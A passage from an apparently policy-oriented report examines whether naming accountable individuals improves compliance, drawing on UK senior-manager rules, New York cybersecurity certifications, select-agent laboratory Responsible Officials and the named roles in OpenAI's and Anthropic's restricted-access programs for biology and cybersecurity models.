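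Larger changes need an act of Parliament. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government says it will remove the annual fitness certificate from the law and let regulators design a more flexible replacement. Firms will be able to appoint some senior managers after their own checks and simply notify the regulator. The government will also repeal the legal requirements to report breaches of the conduct rules and to train staff in them, though regulators can set their own requirements in both areas.

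Senior managers, including those who start without prior approval, will still have to take reasonable steps. Regulators will keep their power to make conduct rules and can still require statements of responsibilities. So the government is mainly cutting the procedures around the duty to take reasonable steps.

The evidence for these cuts is mostly opinion. The Treasury drew on a decade of experience with the regime, an earlier call for evidence and 58 responses to its 2025 consultation, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations. Firms with many certified staff described doing thousands of yearly assessments that added little, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. The firms have an interest in less paperwork, but their complaint is believable because it is specific. A minority of respondents warned that standards could slip, especially at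 smaller firms. The Treasury's response gives no figures on whether certified employees had committed less misconduct.

The case for keeping the rest is no stronger. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) says that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer, which again relies on opinion. Once Parliament passes the changes, researchers can check whether misconduct rises among staff who no longer need a yearly certificate. But if the rules for reporting breaches also change, reports could fall even if behavior gets worse.

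### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York State's cybersecurity rules also offer a test of certification. Each April, banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services must file a statement about whether they followed the rules in the previous year. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign it. A firm that did not comply can acknowledge this instead of falsely certifying that it did.

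The two signers must base their certification on data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance, according to the requirement quoted in Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*. Their company keeps these records for five years. If hackers break in, investigators can compare what the executives signed with the evidence they had at the time.

This has already happened to firms that certified too readily. The insurer First Unum certified compliance although an error in its settings let some users bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. First Unum and a related insurer, Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* suggests that the department might have tolerated the error but not the false certificate. This approach is tougher than the SEC's, since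 an honest error in a computer setting became expensive once the firm had certified compliance.

The department has imposed similar fines in other cases. It fined Residential Mortgage Services $1.5 million in 2021 for breaking the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021). In 2025 it fined Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, $2 million. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* describes allegations that the company did not require multi-factor authentication for web access to its email, and that the compromised mailbox held more than 100,000 messages with sensitive information. Healthplex also took more than four months to report the incident, although the rules allowed only 72 hours.

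In all three cases, the company paid the fine. The fines give firms a reason to check their certificates, but they are weak evidence that punishing signers personally makes them careful. An executive may fear losing her job after a $2 million fine, though that depends on her employer. The cases also followed security incidents, so a firm that certified falsely and was never hacked might have escaped notice.

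### Clear duties with few penalties

The American and British systems each introduced the duty and the threat of punishment at the same time, so researchers cannot determine from either one how much punishment matters. They could learn more by checking whether banks supervised their technology suppliers more closely after the Abarca case, and whether banks with similar migrations changed the most.

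The British experience gives some reason to think that a clear duty can improve how managers organize their work even when fines are rare. The best evidence is the specific changes that firms and interviewees describe. But British managers also faced supervisors who knew their names and asked them about particular risks. An American executive who signs a certificate has no comparable conversation with the SEC every quarter. The British experience therefore doesn't show that a written duty works without anyone outside checking on it.

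Frequent punishment therefore seems less important than supporters of deterrence assume, at least for getting managers to organize their work better. It is much less clear whether rare punishment is enough to stop deliberate misconduct. When regulators punish someone, they would probably achieve more by imposing a modest penalty for carelessness and explaining publicly what the person should have done than by seeking a 20-year sentence that requires proof of what the person knew.

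## Did designated officials make pathogen laboratories more compliant?

Since 2003, each American laboratory that works with select agents has had a Responsible Official who, like British senior managers, has a written duty and a regulator who asks about it. The official runs compliance from day to day, which is a bigger job than signing a quarterly statement. The laboratories also have regular inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who handles the pathogens. They are a good place to look for evidence that naming an official improves safety, but the official and the inspections began at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

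### From parcels to whole laboratories

In 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens. From April 1997, any facility that shipped or received one had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and name a "responsible facility official" to sign for the transfer. The official was supposed to be a safety manager or another manager, not the scientist sending or receiving the pathogen. The rule covered only transfers, so a laboratory that stored anthrax without shipping or receiving any did not have to register.

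Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the fall of 2001. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the rules to everyone who possessed a select agent. The first regulations under the act took effect on February 7, 2003, and from then on the official was responsible for the whole laboratory.

The official's duties have grown from five in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Official* (2005) to nine in the version that FindLaw published in 2025. One addition requires the official to be physically present. Another requires the official to give staff the numbers of government hotlines for reporting safety concerns anonymously. The other two concern inactivation, which means killing a pathogen so that people can handle it without the usual protection. The official must investigate when an approved inactivation method fails, and review every method at least once a year.

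The rules also came to depend more on risk. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, called for security that matched each agent's risk of misuse, theft, loss and accidental release. Since 2012, the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, have been in a separate category, Tier 1, with stricter rules.

### What the official has to do

The official must know the regulations, have authority to act for the institution and ensure that it complies. The official must also be able to get to an accident quickly, so a phone or video link is not enough. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with the CDC, has matching rules for animal and plant diseases.

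A laboratory can have only one Responsible Official at a time, and the Federal Select Agent Program will not approve the same person for the job at two institutions. The laboratory can have several alternates, who need the official's authority when they stand in. The official can delegate tasks such as training and record-keeping but remains responsible for them.

Suppose a technician finds 11 vials of a select agent in a freezer that should hold 12. The official has to report the loss immediately, even though the vial may turn up the next day, and the program will notify the FBI. The official would then compare the inventory with the access log, ask the last few users what they did, and correct the record if someone used up the vial without writing it down. The laboratory keeps such records for at least three years, so a federal inspector can later check what happened.

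The program's manual also says that staff should recognize the official's authority to enforce the rules, and that the official should be able to make budget decisions "or influence these decisions" on matters such as repairs and security. Influence is much weaker than the power to decide, since a dean could read the official's memo and still refuse to replace a broken air filter.

The regulations set no special penalty for an official who does the job badly. Anyone who breaks the rules can face civil fines, which the Bioterrorism Act set at up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization. These limits have since risen with inflation. The target is usually the institution, so the role relies more on assignment and supervision than on personal punishment.

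### The system around the official

A laboratory must have a certificate of registration to possess, use or transfer a regulated agent, unless it is exempt. To register, it must describe its planned work, rooms and staff, and pass an inspection. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024, down from 291 in 2015. About a third were academic, and most of the rest belonged to governments or companies.

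Everyone who works with select agents needs an FBI check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year and refused 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had been convicted of a serious crime. The refusal rate was about 0.4%, but the checks probably also discourage some people from applying.

Federal inspectors typically review each laboratory's whole program every three years and make other visits in between. They made 196 inspections in 2024. The USDA inspects the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC doesn't inspect itself.

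When inspectors find a serious problem, the program can offer a corrective action plan, suspend or revoke the registration, or refer the case to investigators who can seek fines. In 2024, only one institution started a corrective action plan. The program referred only one to the USDA's investigators, and it suspended or revoked no registrations.

The program concludes that most registered institutions comply, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues" in its report. This is weak evidence because the number of penalties depends on both how often laboratories break the rules and how strict the regulator is. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits the program, has published a better measure, though for earlier years.

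HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) covers 500 inspections of 275 institutions from 2013 through 2015. Inspectors recorded 8,111 potential violations, or about 16 per inspection. Every institution had at least two, and the median institution had 22. The CDC suspended only four registrations and revoked none.

| Subject of the rule | Share of potential violations |
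|---|---|
| Biosafety | 31% |
| Security | 29% |
| Incident response | 13% |
| Records | 13% |
| Training | 7% |
| Duties of the Responsible Official | 3% |

The last row is not good evidence that the officials did their jobs well, because inspectors tend to cite the specific rule that a laboratory broke. The officials have to ensure compliance with all of the rules, so in a sense every row counts against them. Many of the violations were also minor, but each counts as one observation, whether it is a missing signature on a training record or a leaking containment room.

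### More reports, and probably not more accidents

Laboratories must report every theft, loss or release. A release includes any exposure of a worker and any escape of an agent past its first barrier, such as a sealed cabinet. Many releases are as minor as a torn glove. HHS and USDA received 83 reports from February 2003 to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. From 2013 through 2015, the CDC alone received 341, or about 114 a year.

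The increase in reports probably doesn't mean that laboratories became five times as dangerous. Texas A&M University paid a $1 million fine in 2008 after it failed to report infections, which gave other laboratories a good reason to report more. Having a Responsible Official can't explain the increase either, because every registered laboratory had one in both periods.

Even in the later period, 201 of the 275 institutions reported no events in three years, while one reported 56. CDC officials worried that laboratories that reported nothing might be more dangerous than those that reported events. A small laboratory that rarely takes pathogens out of the freezer could truthfully report nothing. But a busy one that reported no torn gloves or spills would be suspicious, because its staff or designated official may not know what counts as a release.

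The later numbers are also hard to interpret because they include reports from unregistered laboratories. The program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, but only 83 came from registered laboratories. That is roughly one report for every three registered institutions, about the same rate as from 2013 through 2015. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, mostly ones that test patient samples and don't know that a sample contains a select agent until someone has handled it.

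At these unregistered laboratories, 876 people needed a medical check, monitoring or treatment after a release, compared with 69 at registered ones. This difference mostly reflects whether workers knew what they were handling, so it is weak evidence for the effect of Responsible Officials, whom unregistered laboratories don't have. A hospital technician who opens an unlabeled sample on an ordinary bench faces a different risk from a researcher in a protective suit who knows what is in the tube.

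Serious harm has been very rare. The program knows of no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since 2003, and no illnesses among the public. Only one of the 341 events from 2013 through 2015 caused an illness, and no thefts were reported in those years or in 2024. But severe accidents would probably have been rare without the officials too.

### Officials in name only

An earlier audit comes closest to showing whether organizations that appoint an official also comply. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* (2006) examined 15 universities. All 15 had appointed a Responsible Official, but 11 had weaknesses that could have led to the loss or theft of a select agent. These included poor inventory or access records and gaps in security plans, training or emergency plans.

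All 15 universities in the audit had an official, and 11 still had weaknesses, so having an official was not enough to make a university comply. The audit can't show whether the officials helped, because it included no university without one. Without officials, all 15 might have had weaknesses, or only the same 11. The rules were also only a few years old.

*Regulatory Guidance for New Responsible Officials (RO)* (2021), the Federal Select Agent Program's training slides for new officials, gives examples of what inspectors have found. One institution's leaders had not given their official the authority to act and speak for it, which led to violations. Another official was not familiar with the regulations. At a third institution, the official and the alternate were sometimes out of town at the same time, so neither could have responded to an accident. Inspectors also found an alternate who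 could not open the current safety and security plans while the official was away.

These people had the title without the authority, knowledge or presence that the rules require. The slides don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that inspectors recorded 39 violations of the official's own duties from July 2019 to May 2020. Of these, 20 concerned the annual internal inspection, eight concerned the yearly review of inactivation methods, and none was for a lack of authority.

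That may mean that officials rarely lack authority, or that a lack of authority is harder to spot. An inspector can ask for last year's inspection report and learn that there isn't one. But to learn that an official can't stop a famous professor's experiment, the inspector would probably need to hear about a case in which the official tried.

Turnover may add to the problem. The program approved 46 changes of Responsible Official in 2024, or about one for every five institutions. A new official has to learn long regulations and win the cooperation of scientists who have worked at the institution for years. The program held a training workshop for officials that August, which 241 people attended.

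### When the official inspects

Of the official's duties, the annual internal inspection best fits the theory behind naming one. Federal inspectors may see the whole laboratory only once every three years, while an official on site can inspect it more often and knows where staff take shortcuts. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) examined whether these inspections took place and how good they were.

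Of the 21 institutions in the review, 18 said they had inspected every required area each year from 2013 through 2015. Many of the inspections found potential violations, most often of the biosafety rules, which suggests that the officials did real work. But 15 of the 24 federal inspectors in the review said that internal inspections were not always thorough enough, and seven said the records were not always good enough.

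The auditors chose both groups deliberately instead of at random, so these shares may not hold for all laboratories. Federal inspectors may also be biased in favor of their own inspections, but records from their visits supported their concerns.

The government was partly to blame, because the program did not clearly tell officials which ten of the regulations' 22 sections applied to internal inspections. It published its inspectors' checklists for eight of the ten. An official could inspect a laboratory conscientiously and still miss a subject that a federal inspector would expect to see. The program has since specified that internal inspections must cover biosafety, security, incident response and training.

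An official may also find it awkward to write down what is wrong, because federal inspectors will read the report and it may embarrass colleagues or a superior. Reporting only a few minor findings avoids that awkwardness. An official who expects inspectors to visit the same rooms has more reason to be thorough, since they may ask why she missed something obvious.

### Four failures

In four well-known failures, the designated official's internal inspection did not reveal the main problem.

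| Laboratory | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, 2006–2007 | The university did not report infections | An advocacy group asked for records |
| CDC, 2014 | Staff moved live anthrax to less secure laboratories | A scientist noticed growth on an old test plate |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2015 | The Army shipped live anthrax for years | A customer grew bacteria from a sample |
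| Fort Detrick, 2019 | Wastewater treatment and safety practices were inadequate | Federal inspectors visited |

These cases are famous because something went wrong. Congress doesn't hold hearings when an official quietly stops a dangerous experiment, so the table can't show how often officials succeed. It is still useful to ask why they failed in these cases.

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University cleaned a chamber used to expose mice to airborne *Brucella* bacteria. She caught brucellosis, which can cause months of fever and pain, and was diagnosed that April. Blood tests also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had to report these events immediately, but it did not tell the CDC about the brucellosis until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons,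 had asked for records. The CDC soon halted all of the university's select agent research, and its inspectors found other violations, including unauthorized access.

The university knew about the brucellosis within weeks of the diagnosis. The official only had to report it, which required no budget and very little expertise. But a report would have invited an investigation of the official's employer, while failing to report seemed likely to go unpunished. Federal inspectors had visited in the month of the accident, before anyone knew that the worker was infected, and their inspection had not prevented the other violations. The obvious remedy was to make failing to report riskier, and the $1 million fine probably did that for other universities.

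In June 2014, CDC scientists wanted to test a quick way of identifying bacteria. They treated anthrax bacteria with acid and put a small amount on a plate to see if anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so they sent the material to laboratories where staff worked without the protection that live anthrax requires. About a week later, a scientist noticed growth on a plate that was still in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill.

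The CDC's own investigation found that the scientists had no written plan approved by senior staff. They had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. The Responsible Official may have had no reason to know about the experiment, since the regulations did not yet require the official to review inactivation methods. An official who had reviewed the method might have asked whether anyone had shown that the acid killed spores (the tough, dormant form of the bacterium) and how long spores could take to grow.

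Such failures were more common than the government realized. The program had counted 10 cases of incomplete inactivation from 2003 to 2015, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 11 more. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* recommended clear and consistent definitions of inactivation. Laboratories were unlikely to report every failure if they disagreed on what counted as one. In 2017 the government added the two inactivation duties to the official's job. This is a good use of the role because it gives one person something specific to check before material leaves a secure room.

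The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah produced anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories for developing and testing detection equipment. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found that its sample could still grow. Investigators learned that Dugway had sent potentially live spores to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. When the Defense Department tested 33 of the batches that Dugway believed were dead, 17 contained live spores.

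Dugway did test its batches, but it tested only a small part of each one. Suppose a laboratory tests 5% of a batch in which 10 live spores remain, scattered at random. The chance that the test misses all of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

An official who checked only that someone had done the test would have found a perfect record. To discover the problem, the official would have had to ask how many live spores a batch could contain and still pass. Dugway's staff had also seen some batches fail, which was a reason to doubt the method as well as those batches. An Army investigation blamed the laboratory's leaders, among others.

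This case also shows the risk of relying on inspections. Because everyone thought the spores were dead, Dugway could ship them without the approval that live anthrax requires. Pandora Report's *DoD Biosafety Failures* (2016) summarizes a review by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found that some inspections of military laboratories duplicated each other while others were missing or incomplete. Several inspections that check the same training records are not much more likely than one to find a faulty inactivation method.

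The Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, used steam to sterilize its wastewater until a storm flooded the steam plant in May 2018. The laboratory then switched to a chemical system. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found problems with that system, and with how staff followed safety procedures and kept up their training. The CDC suspended the laboratory's registration in July. There was no known infection or danger to the public. The laboratory resumed some work in November and all of it the following spring.

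The official almost certainly knew about the change to the wastewater system, because the whole institute depended on it. In theory, an official with authority to act for the institution could have stopped the research until the new system worked reliably. But that would have meant shutting down one of the country's most important biodefense laboratories on her own judgment, possibly for months. The CDC could order the shutdown by letter, and its decision did not depend on keeping good relations with the laboratory's commander.

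In January 2024, the government also proposed rules based on this lesson, with requirements for systems that decontaminate liquid waste, along with changes to annual internal inspections (Federal Register, 2024).

In two of the four cases, the laboratory knew about the problem but was unwilling to report it or to stop work. In the other two, staff believed the anthrax was dead, and preventing the accident would have required someone with enough expertise to doubt them. Giving the official more authority would have helped most at Fort Detrick and would probably have helped little at the CDC.

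### What the rules cost research

Scientists have complained for years that the select agent rules slow work on vaccines and treatments. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined published papers on anthrax and Ebola for signs that the rules had harmed research. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a comparison.

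After 2002, more scientists published on anthrax and Ebola, and more institutions worked together. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as before. Authors also left select agent research at a higher rate than before, and there was not the same increase among authors who studied *Klebsiella*.

Both findings can be true because funding grew so much. For example, if the government raises annual spending on a pathogen from $10 million to $60 million and the number of papers rises from 50 to 100, output doubles but the cost per paper triples, from $200,000 to $600,000.

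Factors other than the rules could also explain this result. After the anthrax letters, the government spent heavily on biodefense, and some of this money paid for buildings, equipment and training for scientists new to the field. Vaccine projects may also yield fewer papers than basic research. The study can't separate the effect of complying with the rules from these other factors, let alone separate the effect of having a Responsible Official from that of locks, cameras and background checks.

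The official is probably one of the cheaper parts of the system. A full-time official and an assistant might cost a university $250,000 a year, while a high-containment laboratory can cost millions to build and maintain. On the government side, the CDC received about $21.5 million in fiscal year 2016 to oversee select agents, or roughly $80,000 for each institution it regulated.

Costs may have led some laboratories to give up their registrations. From 2015 to 2024, 105 institutions did so. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed to hold select agents. Giving up registration can improve safety, because a pathogen that a laboratory has destroyed can't escape. But if a university hospital ends a useful research program because nobody wants to be the official, the public loses the benefits of that research, and compliance reports won't show the loss.

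### Why nobody has measured the official's effect

No published study appears to isolate the effect of having a Responsible Official, and the existing data could not support one. Every registered laboratory must have an official, so there is no comparison group. The expanded role began in 2003 alongside registration for possession and many related controls, and the government has no good records of accidents from before the rules. The official also oversees the reports of losses and releases that a researcher would use to judge the official's performance.

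Laboratories change officials 46 times in a typical year, so researchers could test whether inspectors find fewer violations after a laboratory appoints someone with more experience or a higher rank. But some laboratories replace their official after a bad inspection, and the next inspection would probably go better anyway. Changes caused by an official's retirement or death would provide more convincing evidence, since their timing would have little to do with compliance. The program already holds the names, dates and inspection results that such a study would need.

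The government could also run a randomized trial. It could require the leaders of half of the laboratories, chosen at random, to give the official a budget and written power to stop any experiment. Federal inspectors would then count violations without knowing which group each laboratory was in. With 115 laboratories in each group, the trial could detect a large drop in ordinary violations, but not in rare disasters. Every laboratory would still have a designated official, so the trial would test the effect of the official's authority rather than the title.

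### Authority, inspection and the title

For now, the best evidence favors outside inspection. Laboratories had an official who was supposed to find and fix violations, but federal inspectors still recorded about 16 potential violations per visit, which the officials had either not noticed or not managed to fix.

Surprise visits may add more, though the evidence is mixed. HHS OIG compared the median number of potential violations at announced and unannounced inspections.

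| Type of inspection | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Full review to renew a registration | 13 | 22 |
| Follow-up on a specific compliance problem | 5 | 9 |
| Check that earlier problems were fixed | 14 | 9 |

Unannounced renewal reviews found many more problems than announced ones, but only 11 reviews were unannounced, compared with 262 announced. Inspectors may also have chosen to surprise the laboratories they trusted least. In the last row, which covers 66 announced and 64 unannounced visits, the unannounced visits found fewer problems.

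Inspections have weaknesses too. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review, noted complaints that inspectors varied in skill and approach. According to HHS OIG, GAO found in 2017 that inspections might not target the riskiest activities. Inspectors also need to report quickly, because a laboratory can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue each of its 164 final inspection reports (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

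There is less evidence that giving officials authority improves compliance. It consists mainly of inspectors' examples and cases like Fort Detrick, where an outside agency stopped work that the laboratory had allowed to continue. Nobody has shown that laboratories with powerful officials have fewer violations. It is still reasonable to think they do, because an official who can't change anything can at most report problems.

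The evidence is weakest for the title alone, since all 11 universities with poor controls in 2006 had given it to someone. But when an inspector leaves a list of 16 problems, an official who is there for the roughly three years between full reviews can make sure that they are fixed and that staff don't return to old habits. Inspection and authority probably contributed more to what worked than the title did, though they may work better when one person has the job of following up.

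## What AI rules and access programs already ask of named people

AI developers and governments have begun to write named people into their rules, though in much less detail than the select agent regulations do. These rules change quickly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the company's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic introduced three access tiers in October and later opened applications for a type of customer-facing product it had initially excluded.

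### OpenAI's biology terms

OpenAI's biology program comes closest to requiring a designated official. An organization that wants its researchers to use OpenAI's mainline models with fewer refusals must vouch that it has a "named functional lead", who has to watch for insider threats, respond to them and monitor how staff use the program. It must also vouch that it has channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access.

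OpenAI's terms describe this compliance role in a single clause. They don't require the lead to have any training, a deputy or the power to suspend a colleague. By contrast, a Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory needs federal approval and must inspect the laboratory every year. A university could satisfy OpenAI's clause by naming its head of information security, who may never have met the biologists and may not be able to tell a vaccine project from a dangerous one. On the form, applicants check the statements "that apply", so it is unclear whether OpenAI would turn down an organization that has no lead.

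A different person may sign the application. The signatory declares that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence", and promises to tell OpenAI immediately if that changes. This is a little like the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, which also covers both what the signer knows and what they did to find out.

The organization makes a stricter promise, that the information is true "in all respects". Suppose a laboratory manager asks the personnel department whether everyone on the project has had a background check. The department says yes, but it has missed two people. The manager's declaration is honest and based on a reasonable inquiry, but the organization has still broken its promise.

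OpenAI can then suspend or end access without a refund. If someone uses the organization's credentials to violate the terms and a third party sues OpenAI, the organization must cover the cost, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

OpenAI has a special access program for selected life science institutions. It considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access, but its public description of the program doesn't mention a named official. OpenAI may still ask for one in the application, which institutions have to request from their account representative.

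### Who switches on Daybreak

The terms of OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, include no equivalent of the functional lead. They appear on the application page under the program's other name, Trusted Access for Cyber. The signatory makes nearly the same declaration as in the biology program and must also pass a government ID check.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a verification company, Persona, next emails the applicant's contact to confirm that the business is genuine. OpenAI then makes its own checks. After approval, someone at the customer must still turn on the reduced refusals. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the workspace owner does this and chooses which users and groups get access. For customers who connect their own software to the model, an owner of the customer's account turns them on for particular projects.

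The workspace owner therefore handles one important part of compliance by choosing the users. But an owner can choose the right users and still not know what they are doing months later, and neither the terms nor the guide requires the owner to check. An owner may also be an IT administrator who knows how to change the settings but not whether a colleague's test of a bank's network was authorized.

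The guide advises customers to name a "workflow runner and reviewer" before they start their first task. This would separate the person who uses the model from the person who checks the results, which is sensible. But it is only advice, and it concerns individual tasks, so it doesn't put anyone in charge of the whole program.

OpenAI relies more on holding the organization liable. Under its cybersecurity terms, the customer is responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and keys, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The customer must report suspected unauthorized use immediately, while biology customers have 24 hours.

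The last point could matter a great deal. Suppose an intruder steals a customer's key because the customer stored it carelessly, uses the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital wins $10 million from OpenAI. If the contract capped the customer's liability at $200,000, OpenAI would have to pay the other $9.8 million itself. Without a cap, it can try to recover the full $10 million from the customer. A large company that faces such a loss has good reason to put someone competent in charge, whether or not the contract requires it. A five-person testing firm with $300,000 in the bank has less to lose, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full amount.

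OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other cybersecurity safeguards.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's program requires more proof as the risk increases. Organizations must attest to the security controls in the table, and individuals can apply only for the lowest tier.

| Tier | Intended users | Maximum users | Controls the organization attests to |
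|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams | No default limit | Multi-factor authentication; access keys replaced weekly |
| Red Team | Firms and in-house teams that attack systems to test them | 75 | Stronger authentication; company accounts and devices; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks |
| Specialized | Authorized testers of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | All Red Team controls, single sign-on and protection against malware |

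From December 15, 2026, the Defense tier will also require authentication that resists phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal login details.

An administrator of the customer's account must submit the application to Anthropic. Companies that apply on behalf of an in-house testing team must also name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. OpenAI's terms don't require the functional lead to have such authority. Anthropic's public instructions don't assign any duties to the named team leader.

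Anthropic asks for the name of a company officer only when a customer wants to use the model for its own clients. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff run the model on a client's systems, and the client receives only a finished product, such as a report. To offer this, the firm must provide a security contact and the name and title of the officer who signs off. In an earlier version of the instructions, Anthropic also asked the applicant to confirm six security commitments.

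It makes sense to require an officer at this point. Anthropic thinks the risk is highest when someone can prompt the model directly, so it wants many clients to receive only the results. The security firm is then the intermediary between Anthropic and people Anthropic has never vetted. But the public instructions don't specify what the officer must check before signing off. If the officer's signature means only that the company wants to offer the service, it commits the company but adds little oversight. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, which leaves little time to find out whether the officer knows how the service works.

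The program relies only partly on signatures. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Its software also enforces some of the rules. On Anthropic's developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organization in the Red Team or Specialized tier exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users.

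Counting users with software works even if the official is lazy or dishonest, because a customer can't claim to have 75 users when the software counts 80. But software can't verify that the company did background checks, or that a new user belongs to the team named in the application. An honest person inside the organization is most useful for reporting facts like these, which the developer can't see.

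### Who bears the consequences

The named roles in these programs mostly involve signing or running.

| Role | Duty | Main sanction if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory, OpenAI biology | Signs | The organization loses access and may owe damages |
| Functional lead, OpenAI biology | Runs | The organization loses access and may owe damages |
| Signatory, Daybreak | Signs | The organization loses access and may owe uncapped damages |
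| Workspace owner, Daybreak | Runs part: decides who has access | The organization loses access and may owe uncapped damages |
| Account administrator, Anthropic | Signs the application; runs part: assigns access | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access |
| Testing team leader, Anthropic | None stated | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access |
| Officer for client services, Anthropic | Signs | Anthropic can remove the organization from the program |

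None of these people faces a personal penalty under the published terms. Any discipline is up to the employer, which may have wanted the official to ignore safety problems.

Losing access is also a severe penalty. It could ruin a security firm whose business depends on the model, and the developer would lose a paying customer, so both may prefer to treat a violation as a misunderstanding. The terms do allow milder responses. OpenAI can demand more documents or impose new conditions, and Anthropic can narrow access without ending it.

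There is no public evidence on whether any of these roles has reduced misuse. Neither developer appears to have published how many customers it has suspended, how many reported a problem on time, or whether customers with an active functional lead had fewer violations. The developers hold much of the data needed to find out, since they know which organizations named someone and have records of what many of their users did.

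### Proposals for biological AI

The main proposals for biological AI tools focus more on checking users than on naming an official. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published its managed access framework in January 2026. Carter and her co-author, Greg Butchello, sort tools into four risk levels. Above the lowest level, they recommend stricter checks for users who can download the model than for those who only send it requests through the developer's servers.

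Under the recommended checks for the most dangerous tools, a developer would verify a person's identity, scientific background and specific project before letting them download the whole model. The developer might look at grant documents or contact another person at the institution who knows about the research. That person would provide some independent confirmation, but only when the user applies. The checks don't include an official who keeps watching afterward.

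The framework mentions a stricter practice in a related industry. Companies that make DNA to order often ask for an institutional biosafety officer's signed approval before they fill a high-risk order. The officer can stop a purchase, and each signature covers a specific order. This method would be harder to use for an AI model, because a researcher might send it 200 requests in an afternoon, and no official could approve each one in advance. An official could instead approve a project and then review a sample of the requests.

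The people interviewed for the framework worried that some developers lack the staff to keep checking users, and that the usual tests of legitimacy favor rich, established institutions. Requiring organizations to name a qualified official could also favor these institutions. A large university already employs biosafety officers, while a new laboratory in a poorer country may have to choose between hiring one and hiring another scientist.

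*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes making institutions responsible for their researchers. The proposal is modeled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A researcher would apply through a university or company, which would confirm the researcher's identity and vouch for the planned use. The organization hosting the AI tool would decide which institutions to trust, screen what the tool produces and watch for behavior that doesn't fit the stated project. For example, a user who claims to study mitochondria but keeps generating virus-like proteins would face a review.

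The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problematic users or fails to deal with misconduct could lose access for all of its researchers. Hosts would also share lists of excluded people and institutions, so that a user banned by one company couldn't move to another. This could make exclusion a much more serious threat than a single developer's ban, and each developer would be less tempted to be lenient for fear of losing business.

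It could also discourage institutions from reporting. A university that finds one researcher misusing a tool might worry that telling the host would endanger access for 600 others. The proposal tries to avoid this by reserving the harshest penalty for repeated failures and misconduct that the institution does not address, but universities may still doubt that a first report is safe.

Feldman and colleagues describe the institution itself as "the compliance officer" and don't say that it must name a person. The omission is surprising because American law requires banks to designate a compliance officer for their anti-money-laundering programs. Feldman and colleagues also cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which has responsible officials, as an example of the approach they favor. If a university vouches for someone without assigning the task to anyone, the head of the laboratory and the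 research office may each assume that the other checked the application.

Like the NTI framework, this proposal has not been tested, so it offers no evidence on whether it would reduce misuse. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that it would not control models people can download and run themselves, and that a patient insider could still get past it.

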